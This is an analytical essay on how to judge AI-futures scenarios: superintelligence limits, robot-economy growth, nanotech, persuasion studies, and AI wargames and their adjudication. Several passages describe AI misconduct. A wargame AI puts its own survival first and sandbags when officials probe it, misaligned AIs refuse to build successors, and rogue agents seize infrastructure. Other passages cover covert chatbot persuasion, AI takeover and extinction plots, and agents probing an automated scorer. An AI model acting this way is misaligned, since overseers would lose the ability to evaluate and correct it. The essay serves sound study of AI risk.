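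The most relevant evidence would be uplift, because the takeoff depends on AI speeding up its own development, but uplift is also among the hardest things to measure. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was speeding up programmers by a factor of 2 in August 2026. He had a study by the evaluation group METR that found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because enthusiasts avoided taking part, and a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4.

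## When does superintelligence in a scenario become magic?

A scenario that matches events up to 2026 can still go wrong later, when its AI becomes smarter than anyone who might check the plot. The writer can then have the AI do almost anything, and readers disagree about how much to accept. Timothy B. Lee found AI 2040 so implausible that it was hard to know where to start. Lee blamed an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who don't. Mowshowitz, who quotes the remark in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, disagrees with Lee and believes that, for practical purposes, sufficiently advanced AIs "could and would do all the things", but admits to having found no argument that persuades people like Lee.

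There may be no single point at which superintelligence becomes magic, because the term covers too many capabilities, so it is more useful to argue about one capability at a time. A superintelligence might design a better battery in an afternoon and still be unable to mine the lithium for it in a week. Even AI 2027 says in a footnote that Agent-5 isn't omniscient in mid-2028, since it has only a few months' experience of most professions, and that some people remain better than it at niche skills for a short while.

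### Four questions

For any capability that matters to the plot, a reader can ask how it works, what inputs it needs, how fast it is, and what limits it.

We can check the mechanism, inputs and speed in an invented line: "The AI cured Alzheimer's disease over a weekend." The mechanism might be a drug that stops brain cells dying, which is vague but a start. The inputs include patients. The speed is implausible because patients decline slowly, so trials of Alzheimer's drugs typically run for about eighteen months, and more thinking can't make the patients in the comparison group decline faster. The writer could fix this by moving the cure to 2031 or by describing a blood test that reveals within weeks whether the drug works. Either change would also tell the reader more about the scenario's world.

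Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) about what could go right with AI. The essay lists five limits that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would run up against.

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
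- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People get in the way, through laws, clinical trials, habits and plain reluctance.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can break, such as the speed of light.

Amodei doesn't treat most of these limits as permanent. He expects AI to run into them at first and then work around some of them. An AI held up by slow animal experiments might find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, and one that lacks data might help build the instrument that collects it. Amodei guesses that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a speed-up of about ten times. A writer who claims a speed-up of a thousand times has to explain how the AI overcame the limits.

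The limit on prediction doesn't prevent an AI from preparing for events it can't predict. *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a post on LessWrong, uses pinball as an example of a system nobody can predict for long. One reader replied that good pinball players don't try to predict it. They keep the ball where they can still control it, just as people deal with unpredictable weather by building roofs. Chaos therefore rules out a scenario in which the AI foresees the exact dates of next year's riots, but not one in which it is ready for riots whenever they come.

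A limit on AI progress doesn't have to be strict to matter in a scenario with dates. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to two Princeton researchers who expect AI to spread slowly, disputes that there are strict "speed limits" to AI progress. But an obstacle that takes two years to get around makes a great deal of difference to the world of 2029, even if it makes none to the world of 2060.

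### The robot economy

In the race ending of AI 2027, America and China set up special economic zones in 2028 where AIs direct factory construction. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that such an economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it could still buy from humans.

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is ten years if the number of robots doubles every year, and two and a half years if it doubles every quarter. Both rates are explosive by any historical standard, but a government that would have time for two elections at the slower rate may not have time for an inquiry at the faster one. A scenario that describes robots multiplying but doesn't give a doubling time leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

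The team gives several reasons for its rate. In the Second World War, car factories switched to making tanks and planes, and the team supposes that a million superintelligences could manage a similar conversion about five times as fast. It then considers how quickly things can reproduce themselves. A Tesla factory in Shanghai makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and the factory probably weighs less than a million tons. So it produces its own weight in cars in under a year, and perhaps a robot economy could do the same. Insects and plants can double in weeks. As an extreme case, the team imagines an indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

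A critic can check these answers to the test. The algae arithmetic is correct. If one cell is a hundredth of a millimetre across, its descendants would cover the ocean after about 82 doublings, or six weeks. But real algae run out of nutrients such as iron or phosphorus long before they fill the sea, which the appendix barely discusses. The factory comparison leaves out the mines, steel mills, battery works and chip plants that a car factory depends on, which a self-sufficient robot economy would also have to copy. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) answers this objection better because it uses data on American industry. It also estimates that an economy needing no human labour would double roughly every year, and points out that a humanoid robot uses much the same kinds of parts as a car.

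The least supported number is the fivefold speedup over wartime growth that the team attributes to superintelligences. The American economy grew by about 17% or more in each year from 1941 to 1943, but it started with idle factories and millions of people out of work. Five times that pace would double an economy in about ten months, which is something like the team's figure, but the wartime comparison doesn't support the multiplier itself. The team calls the five "a reasonable guess" and says it is very uncertain. The team is less careful about raw materials. It doesn't think the robots would run out, because it expects millions of superintelligences to have found new mines and invented new ways to work them. Strip-mining the seabed is a specific mechanism, but nobody has estimated what it would cost or when it would happen.

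The plot also seems to require faster growth than one doubling a year. At that rate, the zones would be making a little over two million robots a month by early 2030, about fourteen months after the end of 2028. Yet the story has the robot economy filling "large parts of the ocean" by then, and the ocean covers some 360 million square kilometres. Even a doubling every quarter would bring production to only about 25 million robots a month. This isn't a proven contradiction, because the zones also make things other than robots and "large parts" is loose. But the story appears to need a growth rate closer to the algae's than to the car factory's, and it never describes the switch.

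AI 2040 deliberately slows all this down. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments cap it at one doubling a year by limiting computing power. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quoted a footnote saying that world GDP grows by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s. That must be a slip for 200 times, which is about 7.6 doublings in ten years, or an average of 70% a year. Kokotajlo gives one clear limit. The AIs may think at 100 times human speed, but social progress "is limited by the humans who are only thinking at 1x speed", so society changes much less than the raw numbers suggest.

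### Krier's objection to 50% growth

Séb Krier doesn't believe that real GDP will grow by 50% in 2032. Krier accepts that AIs may become able to perform the tasks, but thinks AI 2040's economic model moves "far too quickly" from there to robots that are reliable, legal to use and integrated into organisations, and then to machines that reproduce themselves without people.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the team has explained its prediction at length and that Krier ignores the explanation. One author gives a more helpful answer in the comments, arguing that any reasonable model predicts fast exponential growth if AIs fully automate the supply chains for robots and chips, so Krier must expect AI to stop short of that. Another commenter thought this was a common mistake, because people who doubt such forecasts usually agree about what the AI can do but disagree about how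 much real-world constraints will limit it. The author had found the opposite, that doubters usually disagree about what the AI can do.

In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a journal article, Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Tasks that only people can do limit the gain from tasks that machines do quickly. If a factory takes twenty months to build in consecutive steps, and machines do ten months' worth of those steps instantly, building can go at most twice as fast. If they do nineteen months' worth, it can go twenty times as fast. Nearly all of the speedup comes from automating the last few steps, so two people who differ only about whether machines will do 50% or 95% of the work will make very different forecasts.

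Jones expects the weak links to slow AI's effects but not cancel them. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones thinks growth could pass 5% if AI eventually automates almost every link. The economists Trammell and Korinek agree with the AI Futures Project that growth would rise dramatically if machines did all the work of production, including making more machines. They also find that automating research alone might not be enough to cause this, which is a problem for any scenario in which a brilliant AI in a data centre transforms the economy before it has robots.

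The remaining question is how soon AI could speed up economic growth, and estimates differ. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. Their baseline is 4–5%. Anthropic's economic model reaches 15% by 2030 in its "extreme" scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. In a growth model from RAND, AI agents that can copy themselves add 3.8 percentage points to growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to imagine that by 2030 robots can do every task in an autonomous factory. Their median forecast was at the low end, with growth of 3.5% a year.

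| Growth rate | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, if AI advances rapidly) | 20 years | 200 years |
| 4–5% (Moll and Imas) | 14–18 years | 140–180 years |
| 15% (Anthropic's extreme scenario) | 5 years | 50 years |
| 50% (the figure Krier disputes) | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| 100% (the cap in AI 2040) | 1 year | 10 years |
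| 1,500% (one doubling a quarter) | 3 months | 2.5 years |

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) found published forecasts of AI's addition to annual growth ranging from 0.1% to 30%. A speaker on the Epoch AI podcast episode *AI in 2040* expected economists to call anyone who forecast 10% growth by 2035 insane, and AI people to call the same forecast insanely low.

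The robot economy has a mechanism, inputs and a rate, so it isn't unconstrained magic. Its weakest part is the claim that machines will take over every link within a few years, which is open to doubt. AI 2027's own appendix cites a review of the arguments, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted, with physical bottlenecks and regulation among the open questions. The economists' forecast of 3.5% growth may allow for too little change, since it assumes factories that run themselves but predicts growth that America has managed before.

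Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, would go further and dismiss a whole scenario if one key premise is absurd. That is fair only if the rest of the scenario depends on that premise. Mowshowitz thinks AI 2040's growth figures are too optimistic but that its plan would still work with much lower growth. This seems right for the inspections and the chip deal. It is less clear for the citizen's dividend, because an economy growing at 4% could not fund payments of $1.6 million a year to every American.

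### Molecular nanotechnology

Krier prefers Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a set of services, but Drexler is better known for proposing in the 1980s that machines could one day build things by positioning molecules precisely. The idea has appeared in AI scenarios ever since. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria". These multiply using sunlight and air, spread around the world, and kill everyone at the same moment.

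The story does better on the test than it may seem to. It names the inputs (sunlight, carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen) and gives a way to get started and a reason why nobody notices. It leaves out how proteins, which are soft and work in water, build machines out of something like diamond, and how many attempts fail first.

Two essays by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examine those gaps. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) reviews the science behind the phrase and finds very little. A few theorists had worked out how a tool might place individual carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A Nottingham group led by the physicist Philip Moriarty, whom titotal consulted, got funding to try this, but the project ended without building diamond that way. Decades after Drexler's proposal, nobody had demonstrated even this first step toward a machine that copies itself.

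*Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (titotal, 2023) explains why it would be hard for a superintelligence to replace trial and error with simulation. The equations that govern electrons are well known, but the computation needed to solve them exactly grows exponentially with the number of particles. Writing down the general state of 300 particles that can each point up or down takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Scientists therefore use approximations, which fail in ways that only measurement reveals. The standard ones put silicon's band gap, an important electrical property, at about half its true value. An AI could find better approximations, but it would still need a laboratory to learn where they fail.

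The oldest of three serious replies is that nature already does it. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley argued that no robot fingers could be small enough, or release atoms reliably enough, to build this way. Drexler replied in a published exchange in 2003 that the molecular machines in living cells assemble proteins without fingers. Smalley answered that those machines work in water and can't make steel or silicon. Bacteria prove that self-copying molecular machines are possible, but a writer can't cite them as proof that such machines could make diamond.

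Another reply is that an AI can make predictions without solving the equations. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had measured over half a century. It can predict in minutes a structure that used to take a laboratory months to determine. So the exponential difficulty of solving the equations doesn't by itself rule out a shortcut. But AlphaFold's shortcut depended on those measurements, and nobody has a comparable set for diamond nanomachines.

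Yudkowsky had already made the last reply when he called the story a lower bound. Something much cleverer than the story's author would presumably find a better plan. If so, the criticism of diamond bacteria matters less to the case for worrying about AI, but the reply doesn't help a scenario writer. "Or something better" has no mechanism, inputs, speed or limit, which makes it the clearest example of unconstrained magic in the dispute. Kokotajlo and colleagues saw this problem. They compare forecasting a superintelligence's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, but say their project would have lost much of its value if they had written only that the superintelligence finds a way to win. Their race ending uses biological weapons, which are at least a kind of weapon that already exists.

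A plot can include a self-copying machine without resorting to magic, for example if an AI and several busy laboratories take ten years to develop it. The machine is still magic if it is made of diamond, developed in secret, and works on the first try.

### Persuasion

People used to argue about superhuman persuasion without any measurements, as they still do about nanotechnology. The best-known evidence was the AI-box game, in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to release it. Some of the AI players won and others lost. By the end of 2026 there were proper experiments, and they support one kind of plot better than another.

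AI persuasion beyond the level of human experts is no longer speculative. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence than a change of opinion on a questionnaire, because people gave their own money.

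In an experiment closer to a thriller plot, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, November 2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

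Chatbots seem to persuade through argument. In an earlier set of experiments on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots persuaded best when they packed their answers with facts and evidence, though the most persuasive ones were also less accurate. The importance of argument would explain why the secret chatbot did so badly, since a passing remark about tariffs in reply to a question about a recipe isn't much of an argument.

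This result counts against scenarios in which a chatbot shifts a nation's opinions without anybody noticing. In the interview about AI 2040, Kokotajlo worries that subtle bias could swing elections undetectably. One percentage point could still decide a close election if the effect carries over to votes. But the experiment covered only one policy, and a company with a billion users could keep biasing its chatbot for longer than eight weeks.

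The results better support a plot in which the AI argues openly with somebody who has chosen to listen, which is roughly what Agent-5 does with officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately don't claim that a superintelligence could convince any human of anything. They aren't sure that it could get a typical person to betray their country just by typing to them, so they left that out of the story. The experiments don't show that it could, either. Someone who gives to charity loses a little money and no friends, which is far less than a general would lose by handing over launch codes. Persuasion is limited by what the listener stands to lose, whether they keep listening, and, as Buterin argued about defenders generally, whether they have an AI adviser too.

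### Mistaking the new for the magical

Readers can misuse the test by answering "limited by what?" with whatever machines couldn't do last year. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can find approximate answers. Many readers would have called this magic in a scenario written in 2024. Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. That contradicts the popular idea that AI can only rearrange what people have already written.

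In May 2026 an OpenAI model also disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, so the earlier result was not a single lucky one. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reported.

The imaginary author of 2024 could have passed the four-question test. The mechanism is a search for proofs, the inputs are computing power and the existing literature, and the AI can find its errors using a program that checks each step. The author couldn't have known the date, but passing only requires an explanation of how something works. It doesn't require a precedent, because that would rule out most of what actually happens.

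A result in cryptography shows how to tell a large advance from an unlimited one. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that experts had examined for two years. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find the attack, which effectively halved HAWK's key strength, and the designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The attack was a new idea, but finding it took a limited amount of time and money, and it applied to one scheme that nobody had yet put into use.

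In September, engineers using AI agents twice broke the record for factoring the large numbers behind RSA, an older and very widely used form of encryption. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record went from 829 bits to 862 and then to 896. The agents had adapted existing software to run on idle graphics chips. A scenario writer can't simply extend this trend until the AI reads everyone's bank details, because RSA keys in ordinary use today are usually at least 2,048 bits long. By the estimates in American government standards, those are about four billion times harder to break than 1,024-bit keys, which amounts to 32 more doublings of computing power. An AI could break them if it found a much better method, as it did with HAWK. A writer may suppose that it does, but the scenario then depends on an assumption about mathematics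 that more chips can't replace.

The 2026 results in mathematics and cryptography are strong evidence against limits on what AI can think of, but almost no evidence of how fast it could make progress in medicine, materials or robotics. In mathematics and cryptography, an AI can try a million approaches in a day, learn immediately which ones failed, and use up only electricity. Physical experiments can take much longer, for example when researchers have to wait for a mouse to age.

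Better thinking still matters indirectly, because it reduces the number of experiments needed. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI chose candidates so well that half succeeded, each new drug would need two attempts on average instead of ten. The same hospitals could then produce five times as many new drugs, although each drug would take as long as before. Amodei adds that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, and doctors need many patients and a long time to detect a small benefit. Doctors can detect a large benefit sooner, as they did with the first Covid vaccines.

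A writer could use all of that to bring the cure for Alzheimer's forward. Three years might be defensible if the first candidate is good, its effect is large and the regulator is willing, but the weekend isn't defensible however clever the AI is.

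## What do wargames reveal, and what do they distort?

A scenario's author decides what everybody in it does, so no character can act against the author's plan. In a wargame, different people make those decisions. If the AI's player starts buying robot factories, China's player can tax them, seize them or bomb them. That makes wargames a good remedy for scenarios in which the rest of the world doesn't react. But somebody still has to write the rules and decide what each move achieves. If the designers have made an error of imagination, every run of the game will repeat it, and people may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

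### One turn of a game

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game that usually has four teams: two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything a government or company might do. It also divides its research effort among the entries on a technology tree, a chart showing which AI advances must come before others. The teams commit to their choices without seeing anyone else's. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, with the help of four scores for each team: soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget.

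Here is an invented turn. The American team restricts chip exports and calls a summit on AI safety. The Chinese team tries to steal a model from an American company and sends envoys to Europe. The company puts all its research into a coding agent, lobbies against the export rule and poaches its rival's engineers. The facilitator compares China's cyber power with the company's and rolls a die. The facilitator then announces that the theft succeeded but a newspaper has found out, and by the next turn the two governments aren't speaking.

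A wargame write-up might say, "In 2027 China stole the model, and the safety summit collapsed." That sentence mixes the players' choices, the effects of the rules and the facilitator's inventions. The players chose the theft and the summit, which is some evidence of what people in those positions might try. A rule limited the company to two actions, so it couldn't lobby, poach staff and also improve its security. The facilitator made up the game's newspaper, as a novelist would.

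### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours, and certain patterns recurred. The companies raced one another, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI, as Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* reports. Teams made international agreements but found them hard to keep. People in government roles tended to wait for the companies to move and seldom tried anything new.

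The race is the least informative of these patterns because the designers built the game around conditions that resemble a race between at least four powerful governments or companies. The companies' behavior during the race is more informative, since the rules didn't require them to praise safety in public and skimp on it in private.

The passive governments are harder to interpret. AI 2027 also assumes that Congress and the courts will be too slow to matter, and could cite these games in support. But the designers limited governments to two actions per turn to make attention scarce, and a government with two actions can't do much more than react. Real governments have thousands of officials who work on different things at once. Most players have also never run a government, so they may not know what one can do. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the race is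 very sensitive to who holds power in the United States. If so, a different president might not be passive, and a scenario writer shouldn't assume that governments always will be.

Intelligence Rising is good at exposing worlds that change too little. An author focused on the leading laboratory can easily forget that a frightened rival has missiles, but the person playing that rival is unlikely to. The technology tree also guards against unconstrained magic, because players can't build an advanced system without first making the discoveries it depends on. However, players can explore only the routes the designers included in the tree, so if the real route to superintelligence skips a step, they won't find it however many games they play.

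We can learn much less from the game about an AI's motives, because the teams play governments and companies. When a team deploys a radically transformative AI, dice help determine whether it is safe. This at least stops the facilitator from choosing a favourite ending. But if the designers set the chance of disaster at one in three, and all 43 games got that far, about 14 would end in disaster, and that number would only reflect the odds the designers chose.

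Gruetzemacher and colleagues have good reason to confine their conclusions to "this simulated environment". The patterns they report come from a structured interview with the game's three senior facilitators about what they remembered and learned, so there are no counts of how often each thing happened. People tend to remember a game in which somebody bombed a data centre better than games in which nobody did. The designers also made the game mainly for teaching, and one of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. It has to include some catastrophes to do that, so it is a poor guide to how often they would happen.

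### RAND's AI without a motive

Another programme, RAND's Day After AGI exercises, begins with a crisis involving artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one exercise, called Robot Insurgency. The 50 players played senior officials advising the American president.

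In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, a week later, the attackers prove to be AI agents that nobody controls. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

RAND's first takeaway is that the government needs to be able to identify an attacker quickly. This is close to an assumption of the game, because the designers withheld the attacker's identity and listed uncertainty about it among the decisions players would face. The players worked out why it mattered. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks at once. America could hardly do both, so a wrong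 guess in the first week might rule out the right response in the second. Scenario writers could use this problem, which they might not have thought of alone.

Leaving the AI's motives blank avoids giving it human ones. It also showed that the players couldn't choose a response without guessing at the AI's goals. They wanted an analysis of its psychology and some way of communicating with it. But nobody plays the AI, and the second turn comes whatever the players do in the first, so they can't find out whether the AI would bargain, hide or retaliate. The exercise therefore doesn't test any particular motive.

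The other two failures are in the rules. RAND sets its exercises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that technology and world politics will be much as they are today, with similar weaknesses in computer systems. Over such a short period, that is reasonable for most of life, but less so for cyberdefence in a world whose AI agents can seize factories. Buterin complained of the same mismatch between offence and defence in AI 2027. In every run, some players argued that defenders would need AI as well and asked for a plan to develop it quickly.

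The speed of the takeover comes close to unconstrained magic. The agents go from an unexplained cyberattack to a worldwide presence in a week, and the published summary does not explain how they get the computing power or stay hidden. Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that widely. That conclusion applies to the scenario RAND gave them. They might have had many ways to respond to a slower AI, or to one that needed a particular kind of chip.

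The exercise can still serve RAND's purpose of finding out what officials would wish they had prepared. But the four runs provide limited evidence about officials, because only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those 17 were in the last run. The third run had only one such player, along with two senior analysts and nine junior ones. Smith and colleagues plan future runs in which players may have some of the things they asked for, such as a fast way to identify the attacker. Comparing those runs with these four would be a better test of whether those things help.

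### An AI player who rolls for its goals

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a participant plays the AI. Adler describes taking that role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, at a table of about a dozen people. The player opposite was the American president, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable.

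Adler began by rolling dice to determine what the AI valued. The possibilities include goals that match what people want, goals that don't, and mixtures of the two. Adler's AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to choose.

Scenario writers can easily make the mistake of picking the AI's goal because it suits the plot or because they would have it themselves. In the wargame, dice determine the goal, so Adler had no say in whether the AI cared about surviving. The other players' problem is also more realistic than that of a thriller's readers, because they can't assume that the AI is the villain. Players describe a run in which the West's AI was on humanity's side, but nobody else knew it. Whenever officials tried to find out what it could do, it told them that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified them. After the game, the AI's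 player explained that the AI had been ensuring a smooth transition. An author who knew from the start that the AI was good might never have written that scene.

In another run, every AI was misaligned, and the AIs refused to build anything much smarter than themselves because they doubted that they could control it. The players' refusal shows that a misaligned AI has an alignment problem of its own, which a writer needs to solve, but it doesn't show that Agent-4 would fail to build a loyal successor in AI 2027.

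Rolling dice for the AI's goals leaves two problems uncorrected. Someone had to decide which goals to list and how likely to make each one, and the team's own forecasts of what AIs will want differ widely. A human player also has to work out how to pursue the goal that was rolled, and Adler admits that a real superintelligence would probably think of better plans. An AI that values its survival may not pursue it the way a person would, so the player can still bring human habits into the AI's tactics even when the dice have kept them out of its goals.

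In the exercise, AI abilities are assumed to rise as fast as they do in AI 2027, whatever the players think of that forecast. AI 2027 also drew on earlier exercises, so the influence runs both ways. A game that reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027 is therefore not evidence for that date. The exercise is more useful for exploring what people would do if the date were right.

Designers can also use a wargame to test what happens when one assumption changes. In a variant based on AI 2040, an American president who is more worried and more competent than anyone expects leads an international pause, and in one run the humans won easily. In a later game, the designers made China the worried and competent country instead, and the AIs won easily. One person who played in both thought that China had too little to offer. America was ahead in computing power and could expect to win the race,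 so it didn't need a deal, and even friendly countries such as Brazil were afraid to cross it. The comparison is a useful challenge to any story in which a wise government only has to propose a treaty, but it rests on a single run of each version. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more boldly, and that it had little time to act because the game started only about nine months before superintelligence.

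The later game also tested a claim about how unified the AIs would be. One reader objected that copies of a model with different instructions would have different goals, so the game should have had thousands or millions of separate AIs instead of a handful. Kokotajlo argued that computing power is concentrated. The five largest groups of AIs had about 90% of it, and all the copies running in one company's data centres had nearly the same instructions. The game let the public have its own advanced AIs for a while, and they made little difference. But the designers had chosen how much computing power each group started with, and that choice partly determined the result.

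That player was also unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games, which can gain great influence before they are superhuman at persuasion. In a game, an AI's persuasiveness depends on the person who rules on whether an official believes it.

### The dominant player

Wargamers have disagreed about umpires for two centuries. In the 1820s, players of the Prussian game Kriegsspiel used tables and dice to settle what a cannon did to a line of infantry. By the 1870s, many umpires had replaced the tables, which were too slow, with their own judgement. Both methods are still in use. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) draws on this tradition, especially on Stephen Downes-Martin's 2013 article in the *Naval War College Review*. Downes-Martin argued that the adjudicator is the dominant player, and that people are wrong to think of adjudicators as impartial, because whoever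 decides how moves turn out controls the world that everyone else has to respond to.

This is true of any wargame, but superintelligence makes the problem worse. When a player fires a missile at a ship, the umpire can look up how often such missiles hit. When the AI's player says, "I persuade the general to stand down," the umpire has no such data to consult. The umpire has to decide how powerful superintelligence is, which is what many people hope the game will help to answer. If the umpire thinks superintelligence can do nearly anything, the AI will win, and the write-up will report a victory that came from the umpire's assumption.

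*Wargame Pathologies*, a 2004 report from CNA, an American research organisation that works with the navy, describes a related fault called the hand wave. Events in a game break its rules because the umpires haven't kept track of their earlier assumptions. For example, an umpire lets the AI into a power company's network in round two, reasoning that no human defence can stop it. In round four, the umpire decides that a hospital's network is safe because its staff have changed the passwords. Neither ruling is absurd, but they can't both be right, and a tired umpire with a dozen people waiting may not notice. One player in the AI Futures exercise wanted to trust that the simulation would respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt held back by how little time the game master had to make each ruling.

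CNA's remedy is to write down the main assumption behind each ruling. Other handbooks recommend rotating the adjudicators or having several people judge a move separately. Downes-Martin would study the adjudicators as closely as the players. He also thinks organisers should care more about the players' reasons than their decisions, and RAND's note-takers record both the discussion and the choices. Outsiders have less information about the AI Futures exercise. One volunteer who replied to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, an appeal for people to build it, had found very little about the game's mechanics in AI 2027 and asked where they were described.

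### Epstein's experiment

In October 2026 Epstein published a measurement of how much the adjudicator matters. Epstein founded the Long Game Project, a consultancy that runs such exercises, and took the data from one of its games. The game is about the Hugging Face break-in. In the real incident, the agents had mostly been trying to learn about an automated scorer. Seven roles, including the laboratory, its investigators and a regulator, act over six one-month turns. Epstein used nine plays of 42 actions each, or 378 in all. The players' moves followed a script, so only the rulings could change.

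For each action, the player states the chance of success and lists arguments for and against. The adjudicator sets a target number and a bonus or penalty, and the action succeeds if a roll of a 20-sided die plus the bonus reaches the target. Epstein kept every die roll the same and compared four ways of making the ruling:

- Under the rigid method, a formula turns the player's stated odds and arguments into a ruling.
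- Under the semi-rigid method, an AI judge starts from the formula and may adjust the result, giving a reason.
- Under the free method, the AI judge sets the target on its own, treating the player's odds as just another claim.
- In a panel, four AIs from different developers judge the action separately, and the median decides.

In one case, the player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. The formula set a target of 9 and added a bonus of 2, so the player succeeded with a total of 12. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set a target of 12 with no bonus, so the same roll failed. The formula had given the player a 70% chance of success, and Gemini had given 45%.

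Epstein then had the same two judges, Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5, rule on the same actions again. The table gives the share of outcomes that changed, and the last row gives that share when one judge replaced the other.

| Change | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 judges again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro judges again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini replaces Opus 5 | 7.7% | 17.5% |

When a judge rules freely, running it again changes about one outcome in seven. This inconsistency also accounts for most of the disagreement between the two AIs in the last row. Even if both judged the same way on average, variation between runs would make them disagree on about 4.4% of outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 14.7% under the free one. The remaining three percentage points or so may come from the choice of AI, but nine games are too few to confirm this.

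As Epstein expected, a judge who starts from a formula varies less, but the size of the difference is more useful to know. Of the 378 actions, 271 succeeded under the formula and 279 under the panel. The panel reversed 40 rulings, or about one in nine, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The usual check for bias, which counts successes, would have found almost nothing wrong because these reversals mostly cancelled out.

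The judges also gave no sign of which rulings were unreliable. Epstein had predicted that they would disagree more about rulings that differed from the formula's, but there was no relationship. The judges could also say they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Whether any of this affects a game's conclusions depends on how many rulings each one rests on. One conclusion from the original game was that the next generation of AI agents often takes up its predecessors' work. This happened in six of the nine plays and depended on just 15 rulings. The panel raised the count to nine, and every judge that Epstein ran a second time gave a different count from its first. Another conclusion, that somebody imposes a condition on the release of future agents, rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine plays in every adjudicator's first run and in all but one of the repeats, where it held in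 eight. By this standard, an ending that depends on a single dice roll, as in Intelligence Rising, is very fragile.

The experiment doesn't measure whether the rulings were right, because there were no correct answers to compare them with and no human experts judged the same actions. The semi-rigid method is steadier but not necessarily more accurate, since a rulebook under which the AI always wins would also be perfectly steady. Epstein's formula gives confident players easier targets. It also raised the average chance of success from the 58.5% players gave themselves to 74.3%. Professional wargamers base their tables on data that doesn't depend on what the player claims, but nobody has such data for most of what a superintelligence might do. Persuasion is a partial exception, since designers could now build a rough table from experiments.

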